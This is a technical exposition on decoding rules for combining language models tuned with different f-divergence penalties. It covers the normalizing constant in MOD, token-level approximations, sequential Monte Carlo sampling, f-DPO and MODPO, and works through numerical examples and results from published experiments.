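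This argument assumes that (f′)^(−1) is defined at every S(y) − Z, but its input must be below 0 under forward KL, log 2 under Jensen-Shannon, and 1/α in the alpha family. The proposed lower end therefore fails when the best and worst weighted rewards differ by at least β under forward KL, 0.69β under Jensen-Shannon, or β/α in the alpha family. Gaps this large are almost certain across a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens.

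In the four-response example, the proposed lower end is −10.25 + 1 = −9.25. The formula then gives A a ratio of −0.13 and B a ratio of −0.11, and T is 0.32, but it should be at least 1. T is also below 1 at the upper end, so a bisection routine that checks its starting points will stop with an error. One that does not check them will converge to −9.25 and return negative probabilities.

Using the lower end from Roulet and colleagues, S(y*) − f′(1/π_ref(y*)), fixes this. When Z takes that value, S(y*) − Z equals f′(1/π_ref(y*)), which is in the range of f′. S(y) − Z is no higher for any other response, and the barrier condition ensures that f′ takes all lower values too. The proposition's formula for the combined policy remains correct, and its bracket works as printed under reverse KL and Jeffreys because their f′ has no upper bound.

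### How dropping Z changes the ranking

In the four-response example, the scores without the normalizing constant are 0.300 for A, 0.290 for B, and 0.020 each for C and D. A decoder that picks the highest score returns A, although the exact policy makes B nearly twice as likely as A. Each model raised B's probability from 0.1 to 0.29 and lowered A's from 0.5 to 0.3, so under forward KL the reward for each objective is 1.32β higher for B than for A.

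The disagreement over C and D causes the reversal. Each model gives probability 0.40 to a response to which the other gives a probability near zero, so the constant-free scores add to only 0.63. Renormalizing them would distribute the missing 0.37 in proportion to the scores and leave A ahead. The exact rule instead lowers Z, which raises B by 0.333 and A by only 0.037. B overtakes A once Z falls below −0.014.

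The same four policies give different results if the developers tuned them with other penalties:

| Penalty used in tuning | Constant-free scores (A, B, C, D) | Exact probabilities (A, B, C, D) |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.300, 0.290, 0.063, 0.063 | 0.419, 0.405, 0.088, 0.088 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.300, 0.290, 0.043, 0.043 | 0.369, 0.530, 0.051, 0.051 |
| Alpha, α = 1/2 | 0.300, 0.290, 0.030, 0.030 | 0.390, 0.543, 0.034, 0.034 |
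| Forward KL | 0.300, 0.290, 0.020, 0.020 | 0.337, 0.623, 0.020, 0.020 |

Only reverse KL keeps A in first place, because there Z multiplies every score by the same factor.

With non-negative weights, the reversal can go in only one direction. A small decrease in Z raises a response's log-probability in proportion to the sensitivity 1/(u f″(u)) from the earlier table, where u is now the combined ratio. Under forward KL, the alpha family, Jensen-Shannon and Jeffreys, this sensitivity increases with u, and u increases with the weighted reward, so restoring a negative Z improves the odds of the higher-reward response in every pair. For the mixture of chi-squared and reverse KL, the sensitivity is 1/(1 + u), which decreases with u, so dropping Z gives reward too much influence.

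The loss is much smaller if the decoder samples from the renormalized scores instead of picking the highest. In the forward KL example, sampling keeps about 97% of the exact rule's improvement over π_ref on the penalized objective.

The most likely response under the exact policy is not always the best single response either. A decoder that always returns y pays the penalty

π_ref(y) f(1/π_ref(y)) + (1 − π_ref(y)) f(0),

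and subtracting this from S(y) ranks single responses by the penalized objective, without Z. Under reverse KL, this ranking agrees with both rules. In the example, B wins by 0.06β under Jensen-Shannon, but A wins by 0.16β at α = 1/2, even though B is the more likely response under both exact policies. Under forward KL the penalty is infinite for every single response, so the objective can't choose between them.

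### Why MOD drops Z

Shi and colleagues justify the constant-free rule by changing the problem. They look for the single response most likely under π_ref among those whose weighted reward is at least some threshold C, rather than for the best policy. They reason that the output should stay close to the reference where the reference already does well and move towards higher reward elsewhere. Their Theorem 1 (proved in the appendix as Theorem 5) shows that, for some C, the response with the highest constant-free score solves this problem.

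To prove this, let r(y) be the weighted reward Σ_i w_i R_i(y). Since S(y) equals r(y)/β minus a constant k, the constant-free score is π_ref(y) · g(r(y)), where g(t) = (f′)^(−1)(t/β − k). Let y′ be the response with the highest score, and set C = r(y′). If y′ did not solve the problem, some response y″ would have a higher probability under π_ref and a weighted reward of at least C. Because g is increasing, g(r(y″)) would be at least g(r(y′)). Both values are positive, so y″ would have a higher score than y′, contradicting the choice of y′.

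The proof uses only the fact that g is positive and increasing. Any other function with these properties gives the same guarantee, including (f′)^(−1)(S(y) − Z) with the correct Z or any other Z for which the inverse exists. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer Z = 0. It rules out a response only if another response has a higher probability under π_ref and at least as high a weighted reward.

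In the example, A has a higher reference probability and a higher reward than C and D, which rules them out. Both A and B satisfy the theorem. A solves the problem for any threshold up to its own reward, and B solves it for thresholds between A's reward and B's. A decoder that ignored the tuned models and returned the reference policy's most likely response would also satisfy the theorem, if that response were unique.

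The user does not choose the threshold either. The proof sets C to the reward of the winning response, so C depends on the prompt, the models and f. A user could instead impose a threshold directly, since ranking responses by S doesn't require Z. This threshold would have to be relative, such as "at least 2β better than the reference policy's usual answer", because the policies determine rewards only up to a constant.

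Setting the score to π_ref(y) · exp(kS(y)), with k > 0, gives the user direct control over the tradeoff. This score is positive and increasing in the weighted reward, so it meets the theorem's requirements. It is also proportional to the exact optimum if the user recovers the rewards with the original f and then applies a reverse KL penalty of strength β/k to the combined policy. In the example, it selects A when k is below about 1.22 and B when k is higher. Ranking responses with this score requires running π_ref but not finding Z.

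### Negative weights

Shi and colleagues tested negative weights, which move the decoder away from an objective. They combined a model tuned for better answers with one tuned for safer answers, using weights from (1, 0) to (5, −4). Across this range, the harmlessness score fell from −8.26 to −14.88, while the helpfulness score rose from 7.28 to 8.68 at (4, −3) and then fell to 7.49 at (5, −4). Averaging the models' parameters with weights (5, −4) produced only a single repeated word.

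With negative weights, S(y) is no longer an average of values that f′ can take, so it may exceed the upper bound of f′. That is why the harmonic mean gave a negative score in the earlier example. The ranking can suffer badly too. Giving the models in the four-response example weights of 2 and −1 under forward KL produces:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | −1.67 | −0.34 | 19 | −39.5 |
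| Constant-free formula | 0.300 | 0.290 | −0.011 | 0.005 |
| Exact probability | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.968 | 0.003 |

This user wants response C most, because the first model doubled its probability and the second cut it to a twentieth. But without the normalizing constant, the formula gives C a negative score and ranks it last.

The error is harder to notice at α = 1/2, where the constant-free formula is π_ref(y) · (Σ_i w_i/√u_i)^(−2). For C, the sum in brackets is 1.41 − 4.47 = −3.06, which is outside the formula's valid range. Squaring removes the minus sign and gives C a plausible score of 0.021, well below the scores of A and B. A program therefore has to check the sign of the sum before raising it to a power.

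The exact policy still exists, because the earlier argument that exactly one Z works for a finite set of responses doesn't depend on the signs of the weights. The corrected bracket also still works, because it doesn't require S to be an average. For weights 2 and −1, the bracket runs from 19.2 to 20, and Z is 19.207. The upper end can no longer be 0, because negative weights can make Z positive.

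Under reverse KL, Jeffreys, and chi-squared plus KL, f′ takes every real value, so the constant-free score is defined for any weights. The exponential score π_ref(y) · exp(kS(y)) is also defined for any weights, whichever barrier divergence the developers used in tuning. In the example with weights 2 and −1, the exponential score ranks C first for any k above about 0.05.

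## Does the rule still hold when text is generated one token at a time?

The combination rules are derived for whole responses, but a language model gives probabilities only for the next token, so a decoder has to choose each token before the rest of the response has been generated. Under reverse KL, the log-linear rule keeps the same form for single tokens, although sampling with it no longer gives exactly the right distribution over responses. Under the other divergences, the form changes too, because the choice of the next token depends on the probabilities the models gave to the text so far.

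### How MOD chooses a token

Shi and colleagues treat the text written so far, plus one candidate token, as if it were a complete response. For each candidate, they compute each model's probability for this whole prefix and put these probabilities into the constant-free rule. The decoder then adds the token with the highest score.

Shi and colleagues' full procedure is a beam search, which keeps K partial texts instead of one. At each step it extends every partial text with every token in the vocabulary, scores the results and keeps the best K. It sets aside texts that end or reach the length limit, then returns the one with the highest score. The procedure applies the rule afresh to the prefix probabilities at each step, so the score isn't a running total. With K = 1 this is greedy search, which Shi and colleagues used in their experiments.

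Shi and colleagues write that greedy search reduces performance only slightly, but they also list token-level decoding as a limitation that may degrade results. In slides about the method, they call the step a greedy approximation.

### Reverse KL: the same formula, a different distribution

Write P_i for the probability that model i gave the text so far and p_i(s) for the probability it now gives token s. Under reverse KL the score of the extended prefix is

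Π_i (P_i · p_i(s))^(w_i) = Π_i P_i^(w_i) · Π_i p_i(s)^(w_i).

The first product is the same for every s, so greedy search can ignore it and pick the token with the highest weighted sum of log-probabilities. Beam search with K above 1 must include it to compare tokens that extend different texts.

The greedy choice can still lead to a poor response. Suppose two equally weighted models both give the first word A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4. After B, both give the same ending a probability of 1. After A, the first model gives one ending 0.99 and another 0.01, and the second model reverses these numbers. Greedy search picks A and finishes with a response that scores 0.6 × √(0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.06, while the response that starts with B scores 0.4.

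Sampling goes wrong in the same way. A decoder that renormalizes the scores at each token starts with A 60% of the time. The log-linear rule over whole responses gives the two A responses a total score of 0.119 and the B response 0.4, so A should come up only 23% of the time. In general, the whole-response probability is proportional to the token-level probability multiplied by

z(h) = Σ_s Π_i p_i(s | h)^(w_i)

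for every prefix h along the way. With non-negative weights, z(h) is at most 1 and measures how far the models agree on the next token. Token-level sampling leaves these factors out, so it produces too many texts that pass through points of disagreement.

The cause is an assumption that each model will finish the response itself. Let P_i and P_ref be the probabilities that model i and the reference policy assign to a prefix. Under reverse KL, log(P_i/P_ref) equals, up to an additive constant, the best penalized value that objective i can still reach from that prefix, divided by β. Objective i reaches that value only if model i writes the rest of the response. A weighted sum of these logarithms therefore counts each objective as if its own model wrote the ending, but all the objectives must share one ending.

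Chan and colleagues show the effect in a small test with GPT-2. They gave the model two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and used beam search on the token-level product to find 200 completions. They scored each completion by the token-level product, renormalized at every step, and by the product of the two prompts' probabilities for the entire string. For comparison, they also computed each completion's probability after a prompt that asks for both at once, "My favorite physicist and author is".

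The whole-string scores correlated with the joint prompt at 0.958, and the token-level scores correlated with it at 0.090. The token-level product gave relatively too much probability to "a great guy." and too little to "Carl Sagan."

The size of the gap probably overstates the problem. The beam search selected completions that scored well at the token level, which narrows the range of those scores and can lower their correlation with any other measure. The whole-string scores and the joint prompt's scores also both depend on which strings GPT-2 generally assigns high probability. The result comes from only one pair of prompts on one small model. Still, the gap is in the direction expected from the missing factors z(h).

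### Other divergences: the text so far changes the weights

Under forward KL, the score of an extended prefix is a harmonic mean:

1 / Σ_i (w_i / (P_i · p_i(s))).

The P_i no longer factor out. The formula is a harmonic mean of the next-token probabilities with effective weights proportional to w_i/P_i, so a model that assigned *lower* probability to the text so far has more influence on the next token. For an alpha-divergence, the effective weight is w_i/P_i^α.

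Suppose a user sets equal weights and the first model's log-probability for the text so far is 5 nats higher than the second's (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm). Under forward KL, the effective weights then favor the second model by e^5 to 1, or about 148 to 1. Over 200 tokens, a 5-nat gap arises if the first model gives each token a probability just 2.5% higher on average.

The table shows how this affects a choice between two tokens, X and Y. The first model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the second gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The effective weights have been rescaled to sum to 1, which doesn't change the choice.

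| Penalty used in tuning | Effective weights, first to second | Scores ignoring the prefix (X, Y) | Scores with the prefix (X, Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 1 to 1 | 0.600, 0.245 | 0.600, 0.245 |
| Alpha, α = 1/2 | 1 to 12 | 0.576, 0.202 | 0.421, 0.487 |
| Forward KL | 1 to 148 | 0.554, 0.171 | 0.401, 0.581 |

The imbalance partly corrects itself. Once the decoder picks Y, which is six times as likely under the second model as under the first, the gap shrinks from 5 nats to 3.2. But if one model is less certain than the other at most tokens, its prefix probability keeps falling behind, and it continues to dominate the choice of the next token.

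This also reduces the effect of the user's weights in long texts. Moving from equal weights to 0.9 and 0.1 multiplies the ratio of effective weights by 9, but a gap of 2.2 nats cancels that increase. Under reverse KL, the same change in weights applies in full at every token.

Jensen-Shannon again falls between the two. The prefix probabilities have almost no effect if every tuned model gives the prefix much less probability than π_ref does, and they matter almost as much as under forward KL if every tuned model gives it much more. The second case should be more common in practice, since tuning usually raises the probability of the kind of text that the tuned models write.

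### Penalizing tokens and penalizing responses

The odd-looking weights w_i/P_i follow from how a penalty on a whole response divides among its tokens. The log-ratio log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) is a sum of next-token log-ratios. Averaging it over responses drawn from π gives the *chain rule* for reverse KL:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_t E_(h∼π)[KL(π(·|h)‖π_ref(·|h))],

where h is the text before token t. A developer who samples from the policy and charges it the reverse KL at every token is therefore charging it exactly the reverse KL of the whole response.

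Forward KL also has a chain rule, but it averages over prefixes drawn from π_ref, whereas expected reward averages over prefixes drawn from π. The penalty on the next token therefore has an effective strength of β/U after a prefix that tuning made U times more likely.

At any prefix, each single-objective policy had its own penalty strength, β divided by its ratio P_i/P_ref. The earlier rule for models with unequal penalty strengths multiplies each weight by β_i/β. This gives w_i P_ref/P_i, which matches the effective weight found above up to a factor common to all models. Scoring the whole prefix is therefore the right way to recover a model's preferences under a forward KL penalty on responses. Doing so still assumes that each model will complete the response itself, because −βP_ref/P_i is, up to a constant, the expected reward on objective i of model i's own completions.

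Most other f-divergences do not split into a sum over tokens, even when the tokens are independent. With the α-divergence at α = 1/2, 100 independent tokens with a divergence of 0.04 each sum to 4, but the divergence between the whole responses is 2.54. For 1,000 such tokens, the sum is 40, but the whole-response divergence can never exceed 4. With chi-squared, the whole-response divergence is larger than the sum, reaching 49.5 for 100 tokens at 0.04 each.

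A short calculation finds every smooth generator that does add up over independent tokens. Let u and v be the ratios of two independent tokens. For the divergence to add up, f(uv) − f(u) − f(v) must average to zero whenever u and v each average 1. The second derivative of this expression in u, which is v²f″(uv) − f″(u), must then average to zero over v for every u. The only functions of v that do so for every distribution with an average of 1 are multiples of v − 1. Setting u = 1 gives

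f″(v) = a/v² + b/v

for some constants a and b, which convexity requires to be non-negative. The first term is forward KL and the second is reverse KL. Only these two and their positive combinations, such as Jeffreys, qualify.

For the remaining divergences, penalizing each token and penalizing the whole response are different training objectives that produce different models. Even under forward KL, the two differ if training averages the token penalty over the policy's own samples. Models tuned with a per-token penalty need a different decoder, which applies f′ to the next-token ratios, leaves the user's weights unchanged, and can find the normalizing constant at each step by bisection over the vocabulary. This decoder has the same flaw about endings, because each model's next-token probabilities reflect the value of continuing with that model.

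### What the printed code computes

Shi and colleagues print the code for the function that combines the models, which takes the user's weights and a list of log-probabilities called logp. For reverse KL, it returns the weighted sum of the log-probabilities. For forward KL, it returns the logarithm of the weighted harmonic mean of the probabilities. The printed code doesn't show whether logp covers the whole prefix or only the next token.

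Under reverse KL with greedy search, the function selects the same token whether logp is cumulative or covers only the next token. Under forward KL and the alpha family, the two inputs give different rules. If logp is cumulative, the function computes the published rule, with effective weights w_i/P_i^α. If logp covers only the next token, the function averages next-token probabilities with the user's own weights, which suits models tuned with a penalty at each token. In the table above, cumulative logp picks Y and next-token logp picks X, so anyone reusing the function should check which one they pass to it.

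The alpha branch also leaves out the factor 1/α in front of the logarithm. This doesn't change which token ranks first, but sampling from the output would use the score raised to the power α, which is flatter than intended. For Jensen-Shannon, the function uses the reverse KL formula, which Shi and colleagues justify by numerical precision and the similarity of the two divergences. But the two rules are close only for prefixes to which the tuned models assign much lower probability than the reference policy does.

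### Sampling whole responses with sequential Monte Carlo

A decoder can get closer to the whole-response distribution by writing several texts in parallel and correcting for the token-level error as it goes. Chan and colleagues do this with *sequential Monte Carlo* (SMC). Their target is any non-negative function of the models' whole-string probabilities, renormalized. The algorithm keeps M partial texts, called particles, each with an importance weight, and repeats three steps:

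1. It extends each particle by one token drawn from a proposal distribution. The best proposal for a single step is proportional to the scores of the extended prefixes.
2. It multiplies the particle's importance weight by the factor by which the prefix score changed, divided by the probability with which the proposal drew that token. When a text ends, the score of the complete text replaces the prefix score.
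3. If a few particles hold most of the total weight, it redraws all M in proportion to their weights, which copies promising texts and drops poor ones.

In the earlier example with A and B, about 600 of 1,000 particles would start with A. At the next step, their importance weights would fall to 0.199 because the two models assign different probabilities to the ending. The 400 particles that start with B would keep a weight of 1. The weighted share of A would then be 119 out of 519, or 23%, which is correct.

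As M grows, the weighted particles converge to the whole-string distribution, provided the proposal can produce every string that the target allows. With one particle, the weights have no effect, and the method reduces to token-level sampling. Chan and colleagues found that the approximation improved little beyond about 10 to 25 particles. Varying how readily the algorithm redraws its particles changed accuracy by at most 0.8 points, so most of the correction seems to come from the importance weights.

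Sampling with particles can improve accuracy only modestly over token-level combination. On a word-sorting task with Phi-4, the product of two prompts scored 26.2% token by token and 28.5% with ten particles, and the uncertainty ranges overlap slightly.

The cost is easier to pin down. The table gives the average time in seconds to produce one JSON document.

| Model | One prompt alone | Token-level combination | SMC, 10 particles | SMC, 75 particles |
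|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.33 | 1.93 | 4.62 | 19.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.27 | 2.19 | 4.86 | 26.24 |

Models with different tokenizers must be combined byte by byte, which took 76 to 155 seconds with ten particles. Policies tuned from the same reference policy normally share a tokenizer and avoid this. These figures may understate the difficulty of long answers. For importance sampling of complete strings, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the target and the proposal, which tends to grow with length. Resampling the particles during generation helps, but ten may still be too few for a long essay.

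### What the exact rule would also need

The SMC method used by Chan and colleagues can sample from constant-free rules, including the harmonic mean for forward KL, though they did not test that one. Sampling from the exact rule requires two more things.

The first is the reference policy, which the decoder can run as one more model. The second is the normalizing constant Z, which is harder to obtain. Z is needed before any response's exact score can be computed, so the sum of scores over all responses, which SMC estimates, can't replace it.

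SMC could in principle help find Z. For any valid trial value of Z, the average importance weight is an unbiased estimate of the total probability T(Z), so a program could start from Z = 0 and lower Z until the estimate reaches 1. It could reuse one batch of finished texts for several trial values. But lowering Z adds the most probability to the responses with the highest weighted reward, which a sampler aimed at the constant-free rule may seldom draw. Under forward KL, Z must also stay high enough to keep the formula positive for every response, so a value that is valid for all the sampled texts can be invalid for one with a higher weighted reward that the sampler missed.

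The shift is also likely to matter more for long texts than in the small examples. Suppose two equally weighted models write 200 independent tokens, and their next-token distributions overlap by z = 0.99 at each token. Their geometric-mean scores over all responses then add up to 0.99^200, or about 0.13, and their harmonic-mean scores add up to no more than that. Under the exact forward KL rule, lowering Z would have to add at least about 87% of the probability. In the four-response example, the total was already 0.63 before any shift.

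## How do these rules relate to f-divergence preference optimization?

The exact rule needs models already tuned under an f-divergence penalty. f-DPO, introduced by Wang and colleagues, produces such models from annotators' comparisons alone. It uses the same map from policy to reward as the combination rules, but the normalizing constant drops out of its training loss.

### From DPO to f-DPO

Ordinary DPO trains on comparisons, each with a prompt, a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r. The Bradley-Terry model gives that choice a probability of σ(R(y_c) − R(y_r)). Under reverse KL, each reward can be written as β log u plus a constant, which cancels in the difference. DPO adjusts the policy to minimize the average of −log σ(β log u_c − β log u_r) over the comparisons. This is supervised training, with no sampling from the policy. With enough comparisons between all the responses,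 the policy that minimizes the loss is the reverse KL optimum for the annotators' reward.

Wang and colleagues wanted the same for other divergences and at first ran into an obstacle. They wrote the optimal policy with its constant in front, as π_ref · (f′)^(−1)(R/β)/Z, which gives R = β f′(Zu). The constant then cancels only if f′ is a logarithm, and this form of the policy is in fact correct only for reverse KL. With the constant inside the bracket, as in the earlier derivation, the reward is β f′(u) plus a per-prompt constant for any f that meets the barrier condition. The f-DPO loss is therefore

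−log σ(β f′(u_c) − β f′(u_r)).

For forward KL, where f′(u) = −1/u, this is

−log σ(β π_ref(y_r)/π(y_r) − β π_ref(y_c)/π(y_c)).

For Jensen-Shannon, the factors of 2 cancel, and the loss is

−log σ(β log q_c − β log q_r), where q = π(y)/(π(y) + π_ref(y)).

This is the DPO loss with q in place of the ratio. Chi-squared preference optimization also has this form, with f′(u) = u + log u.

The same policy implies different preferences under each loss. In the three-response example, the first model's ratios are 1.4 for A and 0.5 for C. With β = 1, annotators should prefer A to C 74% of the time if the developers used reverse KL, 78% if they used forward KL, and 64% if they used Jensen-Shannon.

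The losses also differ in how they change the model's probabilities to fit a strong preference. If 99% of annotators prefer y_c, the rewards must differ by 4.6, so at β = 0.1, f′(u_c) and f′(u_r) must differ by 46. If training lowers the probability of y_r and leaves that of y_c unchanged, reverse KL has to make y_r about 10^20 times less likely, while forward KL has to make it only 47 times less likely. If training instead raises the probability of y_c and leaves that of y_r unchanged, forward KL can't fit the data, because f′ stays below zero and the predicted preference for y_c can't exceed 52.5%.

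Forward KL training is uneven because its gradient with respect to a response's log-probability contains a factor of 1/u, where u is the ratio of the response's probability under the policy to that under the reference. For reverse KL, the factor is 1. Once the log-ratio of a rejected response has fallen by 5 nats, forward KL fits the pair almost perfectly at β = 0.1, and the pair adds almost nothing more to the gradient. If the log-ratio of a chosen response falls by 5 nats, its gradient is at least 148 times as large as under reverse KL whenever the policy ranks the pair wrongly. For Jensen-Shannon, the factor is 1/(1 + u), which is one half at the start of training. Near the reference policy, Jensen-Shannon with strength β therefore acts like reverse KL with strength β/2.

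### Why training never needs Z

Z drops out of the loss, but the policy's probabilities must still sum to 1. The softmax at each token ensures this, so training reaches the policy with the correct Z without computing Z.

When a decoder combines models, no network outputs the combined probabilities, so the decoder has to find Z itself or drop it.

Developers who want to combine f-DPO models should train each one on the comparisons for a single objective. The loss uses ratios for whole responses, so they should combine these models with the decoder that scores the whole prefix, not the one that applies f′ to next-token ratios.

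The f-DPO loss can also help determine which rule to use. A model's probabilities alone aren't enough to identify the penalty its developers used, but someone who also has π_ref and some labelled comparisons can compute the loss for several choices of f and β. If the model is the exact optimum and the annotators judge by the standard it was tuned for, the correct choice has the lowest expected loss.

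### What Wang and colleagues measured

In 2023, Wang and colleagues compared f-DPO with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, by tuning GPT-2-large to write positive movie reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. PPO trained on this reward directly, with four penalty strengths from 0.01 to 0.3, while f-DPO used β = 0.1. f-DPO still achieved more reward for a given divergence from the reference. Adding the penalty to PPO's reward made training unstable under forward KL and Jensen-Shannon, whose penalties fluctuate more than reverse KL's. PPO did better when the penalty was a separate term in the loss instead.

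They then tuned Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic HH, a set of comparisons between more and less helpful or harmless replies. For each test prompt, they sampled 25 responses at temperature 1. Self-BLEU measures how much these responses overlap, and distinct-2 is the share of two-word sequences that are distinct.

| Penalty | Accuracy (%) | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.19 | 12.25 | 0.880 | 0.151 |
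| Jensen-Shannon | 66.80 | 12.31 | 0.878 | 0.159 |
| Alpha, α = 0.3 | 59.77 | 12.85 | 0.849 | 0.199 |
| Alpha, α = 0.5 | 61.72 | 12.90 | 0.841 | 0.206 |
| Alpha, α = 0.7 | 57.42 | 12.98 | 0.839 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.30 | 13.01 | 0.834 | 0.210 |

The accuracies don't fully support Wang and colleagues' reading of this as a tradeoff that developers can adjust by choosing a divergence. Accuracy is presumably the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen response has the higher ratio, so guessing would score 50%. All six figures are multiples of 1/256, which suggests a test on 256 pairs and a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon would then differ by one pair, and the order of the three alpha values could be due to chance. Forward KL would have got 139 pairs right, while guessing would get 128, give or take 8, so the model trained with forward KL may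 have learned very little.

That matters for the diversity columns as well, because a model that has learned little keeps its variety simply by staying close to the reference policy. Separating this from the effect of the divergence would require varying β under each divergence and comparing models of equal accuracy. Sampling temperature had a much larger effect on diversity than the divergence did. At temperature 1.4, the reverse KL model's distinct-2 was 0.657, about three times the forward KL model's value at temperature 1.

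Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the quality of answers to the open-ended questions in MT-Bench. f-DPO did about as well as PPO under the same divergence, and sometimes clearly better. GPT-4 preferred the Jensen-Shannon model to the reverse KL model, although the reverse KL model had higher accuracy. It ranked the forward KL model slightly below the alpha-divergence models. In a separate test, calibration error grew during training under every divergence, but it grew less with a larger β.

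### Does the divergence govern diversity?

Later papers disagree about this, mostly in work on reinforcement learning for problems with checkable answers. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) identifies reverse KL as the primary cause of limited exploration, because it keeps the policy in regions that the base model already favors. *The Choice of Divergence* supports this view with detailed measurements. Its main experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries. Bird tests queries like those in training, and Spider tests transfer to other databases. Pass@16 is the percentage of problems for which at least one of 16 samples is correct.

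| Training | Bird, one answer | Bird, Pass@16 | Spider, Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 |
| No penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 |
| Alpha, α = 0.2 | 60.1 | 69.1 | 80.1 |
| Alpha, α = 0.8 | 60.5 | 70.4 | 83.6 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 |
| Jensen-Shannon, all prompts | 57.4 | 76.6 | 90.3 |

Forward and reverse KL have almost the same Pass@16 on Bird, but forward KL does better on tasks unlike the training data. It leads by 5 points on Spider, and on mathematics problems the models averaged 61.0% after training with forward KL and 48.5% after training with reverse KL, compared with 60.4% before training.

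However, these runs differed in more than the divergence. The forward KL and Jensen-Shannon runs trained only on the divergence term for prompts that the base model solved at least six times out of eight, using the base model's correct answers, and only on the reward for the rest. The forward KL term is then ordinary supervised training on correct answers, which could explain the gains by itself. The run in the last row of the table applied both terms to every prompt. This raised Pass@16 by 4.2 points on Bird and 6.2 on Spider, more than switching from reverse to forward KL did, but lowered single-answer accuracy.

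GX-Chen and colleagues claim that the penalty's strength matters more than its type, and they test this in one simulation with two groups of good responses. The groups have rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, and the reference policy favors the lower-reward group by 1.9 nats. The reverse KL formula predicts that the optimal policy switches to favoring the higher-reward group when β falls below 0.25/1.9, or about 0.13. In the simulation, the switch came between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. The forward and reverse KL penalties each kept both groups likely at some values of β.

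Training runs with large models also suggest that there is no simple cure. In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, accuracy on competition mathematics eventually collapsed in two model families under all five standard training recipes, including one with a KL penalty and one with a Jensen-Shannon penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward mode collapse to maximizing expected reward, which a KL penalty counteracts but does not remove. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by that outcome's probability.

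Greater variety than reverse KL at equal β doesn't imply greater variety at equal reward. If π_ref is uniform over N responses, KL(π‖π_ref) equals log N minus the entropy of π, so the reverse KL optimum has the highest entropy of any policy with the same expected reward. Suppose three equally likely responses have rewards 2, 1 and 0. Reverse KL with β = 1 gives them probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, with an entropy of 0.832 nats. The forward KL optimum with the same expected reward gives 0.690, 0.196 and 0.114. It keeps more probability on the worst response, but its entropy is lower, at 0.824 nats. Real reference policies are far from uniform, so the ordering of entropies can change.

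More entropy is also not always useful. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* reports that reverse KL worked better than forward KL for training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics, and suggests this was because forward KL kept entropy higher than the task needed.

Part of the dispute comes from using a divergence both as a distance to a target policy and as a penalty when maximizing reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to reverse KL and suggests forward KL or an alpha-divergence instead, but it uses these as distances to a target policy, the base model restricted to valid answers. Minimizing forward KL to a target means supervised training on samples from it. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that maximizing reward with a forward KL *penalty* is different, because its gradient is not the gradient of forward KL to any fixed target. Success with forward KL as a distance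 is therefore weak evidence for using it as a penalty, and only the penalty determines the combination rule.

Anyone who mainly wants diversity could change the reward instead of the divergence. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of good responses that are unlikely under the reference policy, so that all responses above a quality threshold have equal probability at the optimum. They report more diversity with no loss of quality in language models and in models that design molecules. Models trained this way should also combine well under reverse KL, because the log-linear rule gives responses equal probability if they are equally likely under each model.

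### Retraining for a weighted reward

A developer who knows the weights in advance can train one model for them instead of combining several. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, adapt DPO to do this and call the method MODPO. It uses comparisons for one objective, k, and reward models for the others. The policy they want satisfies Σ_i w_i R_i = β log u plus a constant. Solving for R_k and putting it into the Bradley-Terry model gives the loss

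−log σ((β/w_k)(log u_c − log u_r) − (1/w_k) Σ_(i≠k) w_i (R_i(y_c) − R_i(y_r))).

The last term is a margin that measures how far the other objectives already favor the chosen response. Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 safety and helpfulness comparisons and on long-form question answering. The method matched or beat reinforcement learning on the weighted reward, with about a third of the computation.

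Zhou and colleagues derive MODPO for reverse KL, but the algebra works for any f that meets the barrier condition. The policy then satisfies Σ_i w_i R_i = β f′(u) plus a constant, which still cancels between the two responses. For w_k > 0, the loss becomes

−log σ((β/w_k)(f′(u_c) − f′(u_r)) − (1/w_k) Σ_(i≠k) w_i (R_i(y_c) − R_i(y_r))).

The margin itself doesn't change, since it contains only rewards and weights.

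If f-DPO models exist for the other objectives, β f′(π_i/π_ref) can replace each R_i, and no reward models are needed. With enough comparisons, the exact rule gives the policy that minimizes this loss. The three-response example confirms this for forward KL with β = 1 and equal weights. Between A and C, f′ differs by −0.407 under the combined policy, and the first objective's weighted reward differs by 0.643. Subtracting 0.643 from −0.407 and dividing by the second objective's weight of one half gives −2.10, the second objective's reward difference.

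Unlike combination, training in this way doesn't require finding Z, and the resulting model generates text token by token without the error about how each response will end. It also needs only one model at run time. However, each new set of weights needs another training run. A small weight on objective k also amplifies errors in the other rewards, because the loss multiplies them by w_i/w_k. If w_k is 0.1 and w_i is 0.9, that factor is 9.

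### When f is in the loss but not in the penalty

Some methods have an f-divergence in their name but don't use it to penalize departure from π_ref. f-PO, from Han and colleagues, minimizes an f-divergence between the trained policy and the reverse KL optimum. Wu and colleagues distinguish this use of the divergence from the one in f-DPO, whereas *The Choice of Divergence* groups the two together. The choice of f in f-PO affects how training approaches its target and which errors it tolerates, but perfect training would produce the same policy for every f. The log-linear rule is therefore the right one for combining f-PO models, even those trained with the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

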